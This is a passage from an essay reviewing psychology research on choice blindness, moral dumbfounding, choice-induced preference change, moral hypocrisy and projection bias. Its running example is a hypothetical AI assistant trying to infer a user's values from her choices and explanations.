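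Part of Haidt's evidence came from interviews in which he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students stories about acts that seemed offensive but harmless. In the most famous one, siblings called Julie and Mark sleep together once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students called this wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many students gave up one reason after another and still insisted that it was wrong, though they couldn't say why. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

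Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in 2015 that the students had reasons all along. In their own studies, most people did not believe that Julie and Mark would come to no harm. An interviewer does not refute such people by telling them to set harm aside. Others thought incest was wrong because it breaks a moral rule, whether or not it hurts anyone. Once Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who accepted either kind of reason, hardly any dumbfounded people were left.

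Cillian McHugh and colleagues objected in 2020 that people can agree with a reason a researcher suggests without having based their judgement on it. They looked for people who mentioned harm themselves, endorsed it as a reason and applied the same standard to other cases. Few people met all three conditions, and dumbfounding reappeared under this stricter test.

Royzman and colleagues are surely right that people may doubt a story's assurances, and this considerably weakens the evidence from the original interviews. The later results still suggest that dumbfounding is real, though how common it is depends on how strict the standard is for counting someone as having a reason.

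### Which claim the evidence supports

The best-supported claim is that people misreport the causes of their choices. The stockings and detergent studies support it directly for influences that people had no reason to suspect. Some face-swap trials support it too, because people holding the face they had rejected cited a feature that only that face had, and that feature can't have caused their choice. Dumbfounding gives weaker support. It suggests that the reasons people offered didn't sustain their judgement, but it doesn't show what did.

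Only the swap experiments support the claim that people lose track of what they chose; the shoppers who chose stockings knew which pair they had picked. The swap experiments support the claim for brief choices between unfamiliar things, though the detection rates overstate the effect because some people noticed the swap and didn't say so.

None of these experiments establishes that people had no preference. Johansson comes close to concluding that they had none in his doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006). He argues that the results challenge the common-sense view of beliefs and desires as things in the brain, and he prefers the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of them as tools for predicting what people will do. But a person can prefer one jam, forget which jar it came from, and accept the other without complaint. To show that there was no preference, researchers would have to offer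 people the same pair repeatedly, without a swap, and find that they chose each option about equally often. The card trick used each pair only once. Repeating the choice after a swap would not settle the matter either, since accepting a swap can change what people choose later. The dumbfounded students are, if anything, evidence against the claim, because they kept their judgement after every reason they gave for it had failed.

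### What Anna's reason is worth

Suppose Anna's AI assistant asks her why she bought dinner. She says she had earned it, and the assistant records that she values rest after hard work. The assistant could test how far to trust this explanation by copying the card trick. It could show her a statement that wrongly lists a dinner in a month when she gave the $50 away, and ask her to explain the purchase. If she says she had earned that one too, she can evidently give this reason for a dinner she didn't buy.

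That would make her reason weak evidence about her real dinners, though it would not prove the reason false. Suppose she would give this explanation 90% of the time when it was the true cause and 80% when it wasn't. If the assistant starts out 50% confident that the explanation is true, her answer should raise that to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

It could learn more from her later behaviour. If earned rest is the cause, she should dine out more often after a hard day's work than after a day that was stressful only because her train was late. If she dines out equally often after both, the stress itself is more likely the cause.

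Whatever caused the dinner, Anna's explanation may still express a sincere belief that hard work entitles people to spend money on themselves. A procedure could treat this belief as one of her professed values and check it against other things she says, including her verdict on her colleague. But it should not use her explanation to decide which dinners she had thought through and which were lapses, because she would probably explain either equally convincingly.

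## How choosing changes what people prefer

If Anna makes up an explanation for one dinner, such as that hard work deserves a good meal, she may come to want such meals more. Psychologists have claimed since the 1950s that people like an option more once they have chosen it and justified the choice. If so, offering people choices to measure their values may change those values.

### Rating, choosing and rating again

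The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, a theory that the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to Festinger, people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict, and try to get rid of it. Someone who has just picked one of two equally attractive posters knows that the chosen one has flaws and the rejected one has strengths, and both thoughts conflict with her choice. She can remove the conflict by liking the chosen poster more and the rejected one less.

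Psychologists often cite an experiment by Jack Brehm, published in 1956, as the first test of this idea. In his free-choice design, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate the items again. According to Sharot (2010), Brehm found that people rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Researchers add the rise to the fall and call the total the spread. If someone rates two posters 5 and 5, picks the first, and later rates them 6 and 4, the spread is 1 + 1 = 2.

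### How stable preferences can seem to change

For half a century, most psychologists took the spread as a sign that preferences had changed. Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the spread would appear even if preferences had stayed the same.

Suppose two posters are truly worth 6 and 4 to Anna, but her ratings are noisy and she first gives both a 5. An experimenter who wants a close decision asks her to choose between them, and Anna takes the poster that is worth 6 to her. When she rates the posters again, the same errors are unlikely to recur, so her new ratings average 6 and 4. The experimenter records a spread of 2, although Anna's preferences did not change.

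Her choice doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. If she takes the better poster with probability q, the spread is +2 with probability q and −2 otherwise, which averages

2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2.

At q = 0.75 the average spread is 1. It falls to zero only at q = 0.5, when her choice gives no information about what she likes.

Chen and Risen offered a general proof that the design produces a positive spread when people's preferences are stable, their ratings are imperfect, and both ratings and choices partly reflect what they prefer. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the theorem is wrong as stated, though they recovered part of it. The arithmetic in Anna's case doesn't depend on the theorem.

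Chen and Risen also reinterpreted an experiment that Egan, Santos and Bloom ran in 2007 with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. A child who had rated three items equally chose between two of them, A and B. If she took A, she then chose between B and the third item, C. Children took the item they had just rejected only 37% of the time, and Egan and colleagues concluded that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But suppose the child had slight preferences that her ratings missed. Of the six possible orders of preference, three are consistent with her choosing A over B: ABC, ACB and CAB. She prefers B to C in only one of these, so even if her preferences never changed, she would take B about a third of the time, close to the 37% observed.

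To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen varied when students made their choice. Students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice after the first ranking, and half after the second. A choice cannot affect a finished ranking, so any spread in the second group must come from preferences that the choice only reveals. The table gives the average spread, measured in ranking places.

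| Experiment | Chose before re-ranking | Chose after re-ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 students, who might get a poster they chose | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| 100 students, told they would get the poster they chose | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Most of the spread in the first experiment appeared without any prior choice, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, about half the spread remained after subtracting the part that appeared without a prior choice. A difference that large would turn up about 6% of the time if choosing had no effect, so the result was suggestive at best.

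### What remains after the correction

Researchers have since used several designs that avoid the problem. Some copied the late-choice control. Others used blind choices, in which people believe subliminal information is guiding them, although their pick has nothing to do with their tastes. A blind choice reveals no existing preference, so the objection doesn't apply. Alós-Ferrer and Shi point out that researchers have found a spread there too. However, Izuma and Murayama (2013) complained in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* that psychologists were still publishing studies with the old design.

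*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies that had corrected for the flaw, with a total of 2,191 participants. It found that choice had an average effect on preferences of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). It found no evidence that this result was explained by unpublished studies that had found no effect.

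This is consistent with Chen and Risen's own data. In their second experiment, the difference of 1.00 places is about 0.38 standard deviations. With 50 people in each group, a real effect of 0.40 standard deviations would pass the usual test for significance only about half the time. Their criticism of the old design was right, but their experiments were too small to show that no effect remained once the flaw was removed.

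The evidence still calls for some caution, because the pooled studies averaged about 51 participants each, and selective publication is hard to rule out when most studies are small. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) asked whether the effect should worry economists, who use choices to estimate what people prefer and which policies would benefit them. They found no support for the effect in a large, preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk with real incentives. Perhaps a gamble with stated odds leaves less room for reinterpretation than a picture does. The effect is probably real for some kinds of choice, but it may not hold for all of them.

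How long the effect lasts is less clear. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an early study of books in which the spread stayed constant for 30 minutes, and another of jobs in which it had disappeared after 90 minutes. Both used the uncorrected design, and stable preferences with noisy ratings would produce a constant spread anyway. But Tali Sharot and her collaborators reported in 2012 that choices between holiday destinations still influenced people's ratings two to three years later.

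Researchers also disagree about when the change happens. Lee and Holyoak (2023) note that psychologists have commonly viewed the spread as a way to reduce dissonance, which would happen after the choice. Some brain-imaging studies suggest that the shift happens during the decision, perhaps because comparing two close options makes people look harder at how they differ. The timing matters for idealisation because if Anna notices while choosing that one poster has better colours, she has learned something about the posters, and few people would want to correct that. If she talks herself into liking it because she is stuck with it, the case for keeping the new preference is weaker.

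### Arguing for a policy one opposes

In induced compliance, another standard test of dissonance theory, people argue for something they oppose. People who felt free to refuse can't blame the experimenter, so they should feel more dissonance and move further towards the position they defended. In a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, with only ten students in each condition, the difference was an implausibly large 2.4 standard deviations.

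Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an improved version of the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and analysed data from 3,822 after exclusions. One group was reminded that they could decline, then wrote arguments for an unpopular policy, which in most laboratories was higher tuition fees. A second group was simply told to write such arguments. A third group, also free to decline, suggested other topics for the university to look into. All the students then rated their support for the policy from 1 to 9.

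Students reminded that they could refuse averaged 2.60, and those given only the instruction averaged 2.66. The reminder had worked, because the first group reported feeling much freer to decline, but it made no difference to their attitudes. Writing the arguments did have a small effect, since students who wrote about other topics averaged 2.14, about a quarter of a standard deviation below the first group.

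Most of the students had also rated the policy at least a week earlier. Support rose by 1.00 point among those who chose to argue for it and by 0.47 among those who wrote about something else. A researcher who looked only at the first group's ratings before and after the essay would have thought arguing for the policy had about twice the effect it did. Students who spent five minutes arguing for higher fees were still firmly against them afterwards.

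This evidence casts more doubt on Festinger's explanation than on the change itself. Vaidis and colleagues think that inconsistency alone might create dissonance, even without a sense of choice. Students who argued against their own view did report more discomfort and conflict, as that would require. But the more conflicted they felt, the less they supported the policy afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they changed their minds to relieve the conflict. They may simply have found some of their own arguments persuasive. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to critics, Sleegers (2024) points out that many earlier dissonance studies were too small to be reliable.

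### Coming to prefer the rejected option

Swapping photographs after people have chosen a face is also a good way to test whether choices change preferences. Because the experimenter decides which choices to reverse, the option people believe they chose doesn't show what they liked beforehand.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 people and then showed them all the pairs again without swaps. People chose the same face again for 93% of the pairs that had not been swapped the first time, but for only 57% of those that had. When they had not noticed the swap, the figure was 44%, so more often than not they chose the face they had originally turned down.

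The 44% probably overstates the effect of the swap, because people with a weak preference are more likely both to miss a swap and to change their minds anyway. The comparison between 93% and 57% avoids this problem because it includes the swaps people noticed. Participants may also have been trying to repeat what they thought was their earlier answer, but at least part of the change seems to have been in how attractive they found the faces. When they rated every face separately at the end, in random order, the gap in favour of the face they had first chosen was 1.2 points for ordinary pairs and only 0.2 for swapped ones.

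The change in preference may not last. Taya and colleagues also found that swapped faces changed people's preferences in the short term, but the effect was gone a week later. Changes in political opinions lasted longer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, had 140 people mark on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as that the state should take schools back from local councils. The software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read out the position shown, while the rest also had to explain it. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers.

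Participants rated the same issues again later in the session and about a week afterwards, before anyone told them about the trick. Their opinions had shifted towards the false answers in both groups, and the shift was still there after a week. It was considerably larger among people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. Noise in the original ratings can't explain the shift, because later ratings would then tend to move back towards people's real opinions, and the software had moved their answers the other way.

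Strandberg and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random, so being asked for reasons must have caused the difference between them. The effect could come from the reasons themselves or from the extra time spent thinking about the false position. Either way, a justification unrelated to someone's original answer can help determine their next one.

### When the questions change the answer

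Anna's AI assistant would normally ask her to choose and then ask her why, which is close to what the experimenters did. Let x be how much more she wants to give her $50 away than spend it on dinner, and suppose she starts undecided, at x = 0. A calm evening temporarily adds 1 to x, and a stressful one subtracts 1. Each time she chooses and explains her choice, x shifts permanently by 0.2 towards the option she chose.

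If the assistant first asks on a calm evening, she gives, and x becomes 0.2. When it asks again on an ordinary evening, she gives again, and x becomes 0.4. If it first asks on a stressful evening, she chooses dinner, then chooses dinner again on the ordinary evening, and x ends at −0.4. The assistant records opposite preferences for the same woman, and in both cases her second answer seems to confirm her first.

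The example works because she started at zero. If she had started at 0.5, one stressful dinner would lower her to 0.3, and she would still give on the ordinary evening. Since the measured effects are modest, the order of questions should matter mainly when a person has no strong view, which is also when an assistant would most need to ask.

A researcher can detect the problem in a group by giving half the people the questions in reverse order. This doesn't work with Anna alone, because she will already have answered the questions once before she sees them in the second order. The assistant could ask fewer questions and not press her for reasons, but then it would learn less about why she makes her choices. The problem would remain even if the assistant kept to one-step hypothetical questions, as Stuart Armstrong proposes, and it could grow over a long reflection, where each conclusion becomes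 the starting point for the next.

Suppose the assistant does shift her towards giving, and she now gives every month and sincerely says she prefers to. If the shift began with a false record of her earlier choices, there is a good case for telling her and asking again. If it began with a fair question on a calm evening, she has made no factual mistake to correct. The assistant would then have to decide whether her initial indecision should count against her current preference.

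## Hypocrisy in moral judgement

What people condemn in others is also evidence of what they value, and an assistant can collect it without asking them to make another choice. Anna's verdict on her colleague suggests she thinks people should give their spare money away, but she excuses her own dinners. Most people would call that hypocrisy, a word that covers several faults. An assistant would need to know which fault Anna has before it could tell which of her values are sincere.

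### Three kinds of hypocrisy

Weakness of will means failing to live up to a standard one really holds. Anna may believe she ought to give, but order dinner anyway because she is tired.

Keeping up appearances means wanting to seem moral, to others or to oneself, while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. Anna may praise giving because people admire generosity, but give only when it suits her. In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, Batson and Thompson (2001) reserve the term "moral hypocrisy" for this motive. They contrast it with "overpowered integrity", their name for a kind of weakness of will in which someone sincerely means to act morally but gives up once the sacrifice becomes clear.

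A double standard means judging oneself or one's group more leniently than other people for the same act. Anna has a double standard if she would still call her colleague selfish after learning that his day had been as bad as hers.

These faults can occur separately. A weak-willed person may judge herself as harshly as she judges others, and someone who never lies can excuse a friend's lie but condemn a stranger's.

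They also call for different corrections. If Anna is weak-willed, her professed value is sincere and an assistant could help her act on it. If she is keeping up appearances, she values a reputation or a flattering picture of herself, and sending all her money to charity would be much more generous than she wants to be. If she has a double standard, she could become consistent by either condemning her own dinners or forgiving her colleague's.

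### Batson's task-assignment experiments

The best-known evidence that people try to appear moral comes from the psychologist Daniel Batson. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues, 1997) describes a study in which 80 female students each assigned two tasks, one to herself and one to another participant. One task offered a reward and the other was dull. Each student believed that nobody would know how she had decided.

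In the first study, 16 of 20 students gave themselves the good task, and only one said afterwards that this was moral. In the second, the experimenters suggested tossing a coin as a fair method but left the choice open. Ten of 20 students tossed it, and nine of them took the good task. If all ten had followed the result of a fair toss, an outcome at least that favourable would have happened about 1% of the time (11/1,024). About five should have lost the toss, but only one gave the good task away, so roughly four in five of the losers seem to have ignored the result. This estimate is very rough because only ten students tossed the coin.

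Students who took the good task after tossing the coin also rated their decision as more moral than those who took it without tossing. Students who won the toss honestly might have raised that average. Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) tested this explanation in *Moral Hypocrisy: Addressing Some Alternatives* and found no support for it, or for the idea that people fudged the toss because they weren't thinking about social standards.

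People could have fooled themselves about the toss by deciding only after it landed that heads gave them the good task. In *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* (1999), Batson's group tested this with a coin labelled to show who would get which task. The results were still unfair. But when people sat in front of a mirror, which makes them more aware of themselves, the tosses came out fair. Batson's group concluded that people normally avoid comparing what they do with their standards, and that the mirror forced the comparison.

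When the experimenters had not drawn attention to moral standards beforehand, the self-awareness created by the mirror made people act less morally and adjust their standards to fit what they had done. This complicates attempts to find a person's values by having them examine themselves more closely. Anna might respond to such an exercise by giving more, or by deciding that giving never mattered much.

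All these experiments were small, and a similar result has since failed to replicate. In a 2008 study, students took a test on which they could cheat. Those who had recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who had recalled ten books. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* pooled new attempts from laboratories that together tested 5,786 people. This time, those who recalled the commandments claimed to have solved slightly more puzzles, but the difference could be due to chance. This doesn't refute Batson's mirror result, because recalling commandments isn't the same as facing a mirror, but his result needs a large replication before it can support strong conclusions.

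### Whether fudging a coin toss is hypocrisy

Some critics doubt that Batson's students were hypocrites. *Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants?* argues that Batson overlooked a conflict between two moral norms. When only one person can have the good task, people may think it legitimate to look after themselves, and the experimenter then prompts them to endorse a more selfless standard. This could explain the first study, where students took the good task and afterwards agreed that doing so wasn't moral. It explains the coin tosses less well, because students who felt entitled to the good task could have taken it without tossing. Still, some may have tossed the coin only because the experimenter had recommended it.

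In *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue* (May, 2017), the philosopher Joshua May draws a more hopeful conclusion from the fudged tosses. Nobody else could see the toss, so people who cared only about their reputation could have skipped it. May thinks the students who fudged it needed to justify their choice to themselves, and that only someone who already cares about being moral would have this need. He thinks they probably had both selfish and moral motives.

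May is right that the students wanted something besides the good task. But if a fudged toss was enough to satisfy their wish to be fair, the wish was weak. A better test is to offer people a coin toss they can't fudge. Someone who wants a fair result and fears her own weakness should welcome it, while someone who wants only to appear fair should avoid it.

*Moral Hypocrisy: Impression Management or Self-Deception?* reports three studies with 256 people that included a version of this test. Participants decided how to split money between themselves and someone else, and would leave the decision to a supposedly fair coin only if they could fudge the result. The paper concludes that hypocrites don't deceive themselves, since they seem to know which coin to avoid. The hypocrites in these studies also valued conformity more, as one would expect of people trying to look good to others.

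Larger experiments that didn't use a coin also confirm that people use excuses to be selfish. In *Moral Wiggle Room and Group Favoritism among Political Partisans*, Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024) had American partisans choose payments for themselves and a partner just before the 2022 midterm elections. When participants could see what their partner would receive, they favoured members of their own party. When the partner's payment was hidden at first, they used their ignorance as an excuse to act selfishly, whichever party the partner belonged to. An observer who saw only the choices made with the partner's payment visible would have overestimated how much participants cared about their political allies.

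An audience can have the reverse effect. Bian, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Presence and Behavior of In-Group and Out-Group Strangers*, compared the share of their money that people said they would donate with the share they gave. The two shares did not differ significantly when strangers from their own group were present. A procedure that inferred people's values from their conduct would therefore judge someone more generous if their group was watching.

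### Leniency towards oneself and one's group

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno adapted Batson's design to study double standards. In their 2007 experiment, people could give themselves an easy task and leave a hard one to somebody else. Those who did so rated their own decision as fairer than other participants rated a stranger's identical decision.

Valdesolo and DeSteno also put some participants into groups with meaningless labels, supposedly based on whether they overestimated or underestimated the number of dots on a screen. These participants judged a selfish decision by a member of their own group about as leniently as people judged their own selfish decisions, and judged the same decision by a member of the other group about as harshly as people judged a stranger's.

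A year later Valdesolo and DeSteno asked where the leniency comes from. According to Sharon Begley, in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, 94 people chose between looking for hidden images in a photo and solving maths and logic problems. Some of them judged the fairness of the decision while doing another mental task. Northeastern University, where both researchers worked, reported that people again judged themselves more leniently than they judged others, but that the difference disappeared when they were occupied with the other task. Valdesolo and DeSteno inferred that people react to their own unfairness as strongly as to anyone else's, and then reason their way to an excuse if they have enough mental capacity to spare.

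If they are right, more thought can make a moral judgement worse. In *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel took the experiment to support his suspicion that moral reflection sometimes improves behaviour and sometimes only strengthens people's rationalisations. Idealising Anna's values by giving her more time to think about her dinners might therefore only help her find better excuses for them.

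But the leniency found in the original experiment has not replicated well. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the 2007 experiment online with 610 Americans, up from 76 participants in the original. The dot-guessing groups discussed their membership in a chat room, then learned that they or someone else would assign an 8-minute picture puzzle and 20 minutes of hard logic problems. The analysis left out "altruists", who took the hard task themselves, as the Association for Psychological Science (APS) explains in *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*. The remaining participants generally rated the assignments as equally fair whether they, a member of their own group or a member of the other group had made them. Only people who identified strongly with their new group favoured it.

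A second experiment used political parties instead of the dot groups and had 606 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans. This time people judged the other side's decisions as less fair, whether or not they felt strongly attached to their own party. When the researchers combined the two experiments, people rated members of their own group as fairer. Robertson and colleagues describe the party result as hostility towards opponents, and the result among strongly attached members of the dot groups as favouritism towards their own side.

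This replication tested only for double standards, not whether people fudge coin flips or fail to act on standards they hold. It didn't include the mental load either, but it still weakens the finding that load stops people favouring themselves, because if they don't favour themselves, there is nothing for load to remove. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists it as the only replication of the 2007 study and classes it as failed.

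In a newer study of mental load, *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 150 students to rate how acceptable various misdeeds were when they imagined committing them and when someone else did. On average, students rated their own imagined misdeeds as more acceptable by 0.50 points normally, 0.03 while remembering strings of letters and numbers, and 1.01 after a tiring test of attention. The last two groups differed by 3.1 standard deviations, an even larger effect than the implausible result in Croyle and Cooper's dissonance experiment. It would be unwise to rely on these figures without a replication.

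Double standards may also be more honest than they look. Rai and Holyoak (2011) point out that accusations of hypocrisy usually assume that two cases are essentially the same and that the accused person knows this or should know it. But Anna knows how hard her own day was and can usually only guess at her colleague's. She may be applying the same rule to both of them, that a hard day earns a rest, but with different information about each.

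Even with full information, people have some freedom in how they judge an act, because they can choose what to compare it with. According to APS's summary of their article, Daniel Effron and colleagues argue that people excuse behaviour by imagining suitable alternatives to it. Anna can tell herself that she would have given if her train had been on time and that her colleague would have gone to dinner anyway, and nobody can check either claim.

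### Predicting one's own moral behaviour

An assistant could also ask Anna what she would do in a future dilemma, but many people overestimate how well they will behave. In a 2000 study by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a flower in a coming charity sale, but only 43% did. They predicted that 56% of other students would buy one, which was much closer to the actual figure.

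People can also underestimate how morally they will act. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (2011), Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould gave some people a maths task on which they could cheat, and asked others to predict how much they would cheat on it. Those who took it cheated less than the others predicted. They also showed more physical arousal, measured by heart activity and sweat on the skin, and this statistically accounted for part of the gap. Teper, Tullett and colleagues suggest in *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts* (2015) that forecasters fail to anticipate how they will feel when the temptation is real.

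*Revisiting the Moral Forecasting Error* (Bø and Sjåstad, 2024) replicated this in two preregistered experiments with 1,839 Canadians and 1,381 Americans. In both, predicted cheating on the maths task was about 0.7 standard deviations higher than actual cheating. The effect seems reliable for this task, but it didn't appear in a "mind game", where people report something only they can know, such as whether a private guess was right. An attempt to make the forecasts more accurate had almost no effect.

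Participants in both experiments expected other people to cheat much more than they themselves would. That expectation seems too pessimistic. Jareef Martuza's *Essays in Moral Decisions* (2024) pooled 31 comparisons covering 8,127 people, who overestimated others' dishonesty by 14 percentage points on average.

These results make it risky to assume that people always act less morally than they say they would. Anna's prediction of what she would do depends on her values, but also on how she sees herself and how she expects to feel. If she predicts that she would keep the money, she may be underestimating her generosity.

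### Competing explanations

Robert Kurzban, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks we should expect people's words and deeds to be inconsistent. In *Hypocrisy: How Evolution Guarantees Human Inconsistency*, he argues that the brain consists of specialised systems with different functions, some of which work against each other. If one system produces Anna's speeches about giving and another leads her to book a table, the two don't express the opinion of a single central self. Her praise of giving and her wish for dinner could both be sincere, and it would be a mistake to look for one set of values behind them.

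William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes her own story doesn't look nervous or have to keep track of a lie, and people may punish her less if they discover the truth. On this account, Anna sincerely believes that she values giving, but partly because the belief makes others trust her. She may not be willing to give up much to act on that belief.

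People have reason to profess stricter standards than they keep. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports six studies with 3,545 people, in which speakers who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, could fare worse socially than hypocrites who condemned all lying. Admitting one's own lapses seems safer than relaxing the rule. In research by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, which APS describes in *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, people who condemned an act but admitted sometimes doing it were judged no more harshly than people who did it and said nothing. So if Anna wants to be liked, she does best to praise giving and admit to the occasional dinner, whatever she values.

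Weakness of will could explain Anna's behaviour without any hidden strategy. It is also the explanation most favourable to idealisation, because it implies that she already has a standard she wants to follow. The table compares these accounts with deliberate pretence.

| Explanation | Is the professed value sincere? | What we should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will | Yes | Regret after a lapse, and willingness to have temptation removed |
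| Deliberate pretence | No | Less moral behaviour in private, and avoidance of binding commitments |
| Self-deception | Yes, but partly because it impresses others | Avoidance of facts that would spoil the story |
| Separate mental systems | Yes, and so is the conflicting desire | Inconsistency even without an audience or an excuse |

The results with Batson's labelled coin and the hidden payments in the partisan experiment fit self-deception, since people seemed to avoid looking too closely at what they were doing. Participants' refusal to use a coin they couldn't fudge fits deliberate pretence better, but self-deception is still possible because people may avoid an honest coin without admitting to themselves why. Batson and Thompson found evidence of both hypocrisy and overpowered integrity, so some of the people who acted unfairly probably meant to be fair at first.

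Kurzban's theory is harder to test. It predicts that people will be inconsistent, but so do the other theories, and unless it specifies which system will win in which situation, it is compatible with almost any result. It is more useful as a warning against assuming that when Anna's statements and actions conflict, one of them must be a mistake.

Anna's assistant could try to tell the explanations apart by offering her a standing order that sends the $50 to charity before she can spend it. If she is weak-willed, she should accept and be glad of it later. If she is only keeping up appearances, she should find reasons to refuse, especially if nobody will hear about the donations. The assistant could also describe a colleague who had a day exactly like hers and went out to dinner. If she forgives him, her earlier verdict probably came from not knowing about his day. If she still calls him selfish,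 she has a double standard.

The timing of the offer also matters. If Anna signs up for the standing order on a calm evening, she shows only what she wants when calm. It would be stronger evidence of weakness of will if she signed up on a stressful evening, with the menu already in front of her, for payments starting the next month. Even then, none of these experiments can settle whether her words or her conduct should count as her real values.

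## Preferences that change with mood and bodily need

If Anna signs a standing order on a calm evening, it will also apply on stressful ones. Whether this is a problem depends on how stress affects her. She may benefit more from a dinner out when she is exhausted, just as people benefit more from food when they are hungry. Or stress may distort her decisions about future evenings when she will no longer be stressed.

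Economists can describe a change in what is good for someone with a state-dependent utility function, u(c, s), where c is what the person consumes and s is their state. Suppose a snack is worth 10 to someone when they are hungry and 2 when they are full. If they pay 5 for it before lunch and turn it down at that price afterwards, they are consistent. Like splitting Anna's dinners into calm and stressful ones, this makes behaviour consistent by describing the options more finely. But an observer can check whether someone is hungry without looking at what they buy.

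The difficulty comes when people make choices in one mood or bodily state for a time when they will be in another, like a hungry shopper buying food for the week.

### Projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They call this projection bias, because people project their present tastes onto the future. In their simplest model,

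predicted utility = (1 − α)·u(c, future state) + α·u(c, present state).

Here α runs from 0, for someone who predicts their tastes correctly, to 1, for someone who expects no change. Take α = 0.5 and a snack that is worth 10 to a person when hungry and 2 when full. A hungry person ordering the snack for after lunch predicts that it will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. At a price of 4 they will order it and regret it. A full person ordering for a time when they will be hungry also predicts 6, so they would turn the snack down at a price of 8, wrongly, because it will be worth 10.

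This is a favourable case for idealisation, because the person has one set of preferences and would want to correct their mistake about it. Someone who knew α and the snack's present value could work backwards from the prediction to calculate its later value as (6 − 0.5 × 10)/0.5 = 2. But α is unlikely to be a single number. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that their formula implies people are as bad at imagining thirst as at imagining a cocaine addiction, and they consider it too restrictive for a general definition.

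They cite an experiment in which people given a coffee mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while people without one offered $1.85, a gap economists call the endowment effect. Each side then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both guesses were just over halfway from the guesser's own price to the true one, as the formula predicts with an α of about 0.45. These were guesses about other people, but in another study people also underestimated how much they would ask for a mug once they owned it.

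Projection bias does most harm when a decision is hard to undo. Suppose a restaurant offers Anna ten dinner vouchers for $450. A dinner is worth $40 to her on average, so the ten are worth $400 and she shouldn't buy them. On a bad evening, though, a dinner is worth $60 to her, and with α = 0.5 she values the vouchers at

$400 + 0.5 × 10 × ($60 − $40) = $500.

On a good evening she undervalues them and says no, but she can still change her mind later. She can't do that after buying, so if the offer stays open long enough, she will end up buying them on a bad evening. Loewenstein and colleagues think this could help justify laws that let customers cancel a purchase within a few days.

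Their model also offers an innocent explanation for some broken promises. People who get richer become used to a higher standard of living, but they underestimate this in advance. So they may plan to give away more of their future wealth than they later do, and look like hypocrites when they only misjudged how much they would want for themselves.

### How well people predict what they will want

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees chose a week ahead between fruit and unhealthy snacks such as chocolate bars and crisps. They made this choice either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and they knew which of these two times the snack would arrive. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

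| | Snack would arrive when they were hungry | Snack would arrive when they were full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose when full | 56% | 26% |

People allowed for how hungry they would be, but their present hunger also influenced their choices. Suppose people chose correctly when their present and future states matched, and these shares can stand in for utilities. Then α is (42 − 26)/(78 − 26), or about 0.31, for hungry people and (78 − 56)/(78 − 26), or about 0.42, for full people. These are rough estimates from 50 people in each group. Read and van Leeuwen also inferred hunger from the time of day instead of measuring it, so something else about late afternoons may have contributed.

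A week later the experimenters let everyone choose again, pretending not to know what each person had picked. Among people who had first chosen fruit, 82% of those who were now hungry switched to an unhealthy snack, as did 62–69% of those who had just eaten, while hardly anyone switched to fruit.

Projection bias can't explain most of this. Some people chose a snack after lunch, to eat after lunch on a later day, so they already knew how it felt to be full. Only 26% of them picked an unhealthy snack in advance, but about 70% took one when the snacks were in front of them. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such people know what they will want, but they expect to show more restraint later than they show now.

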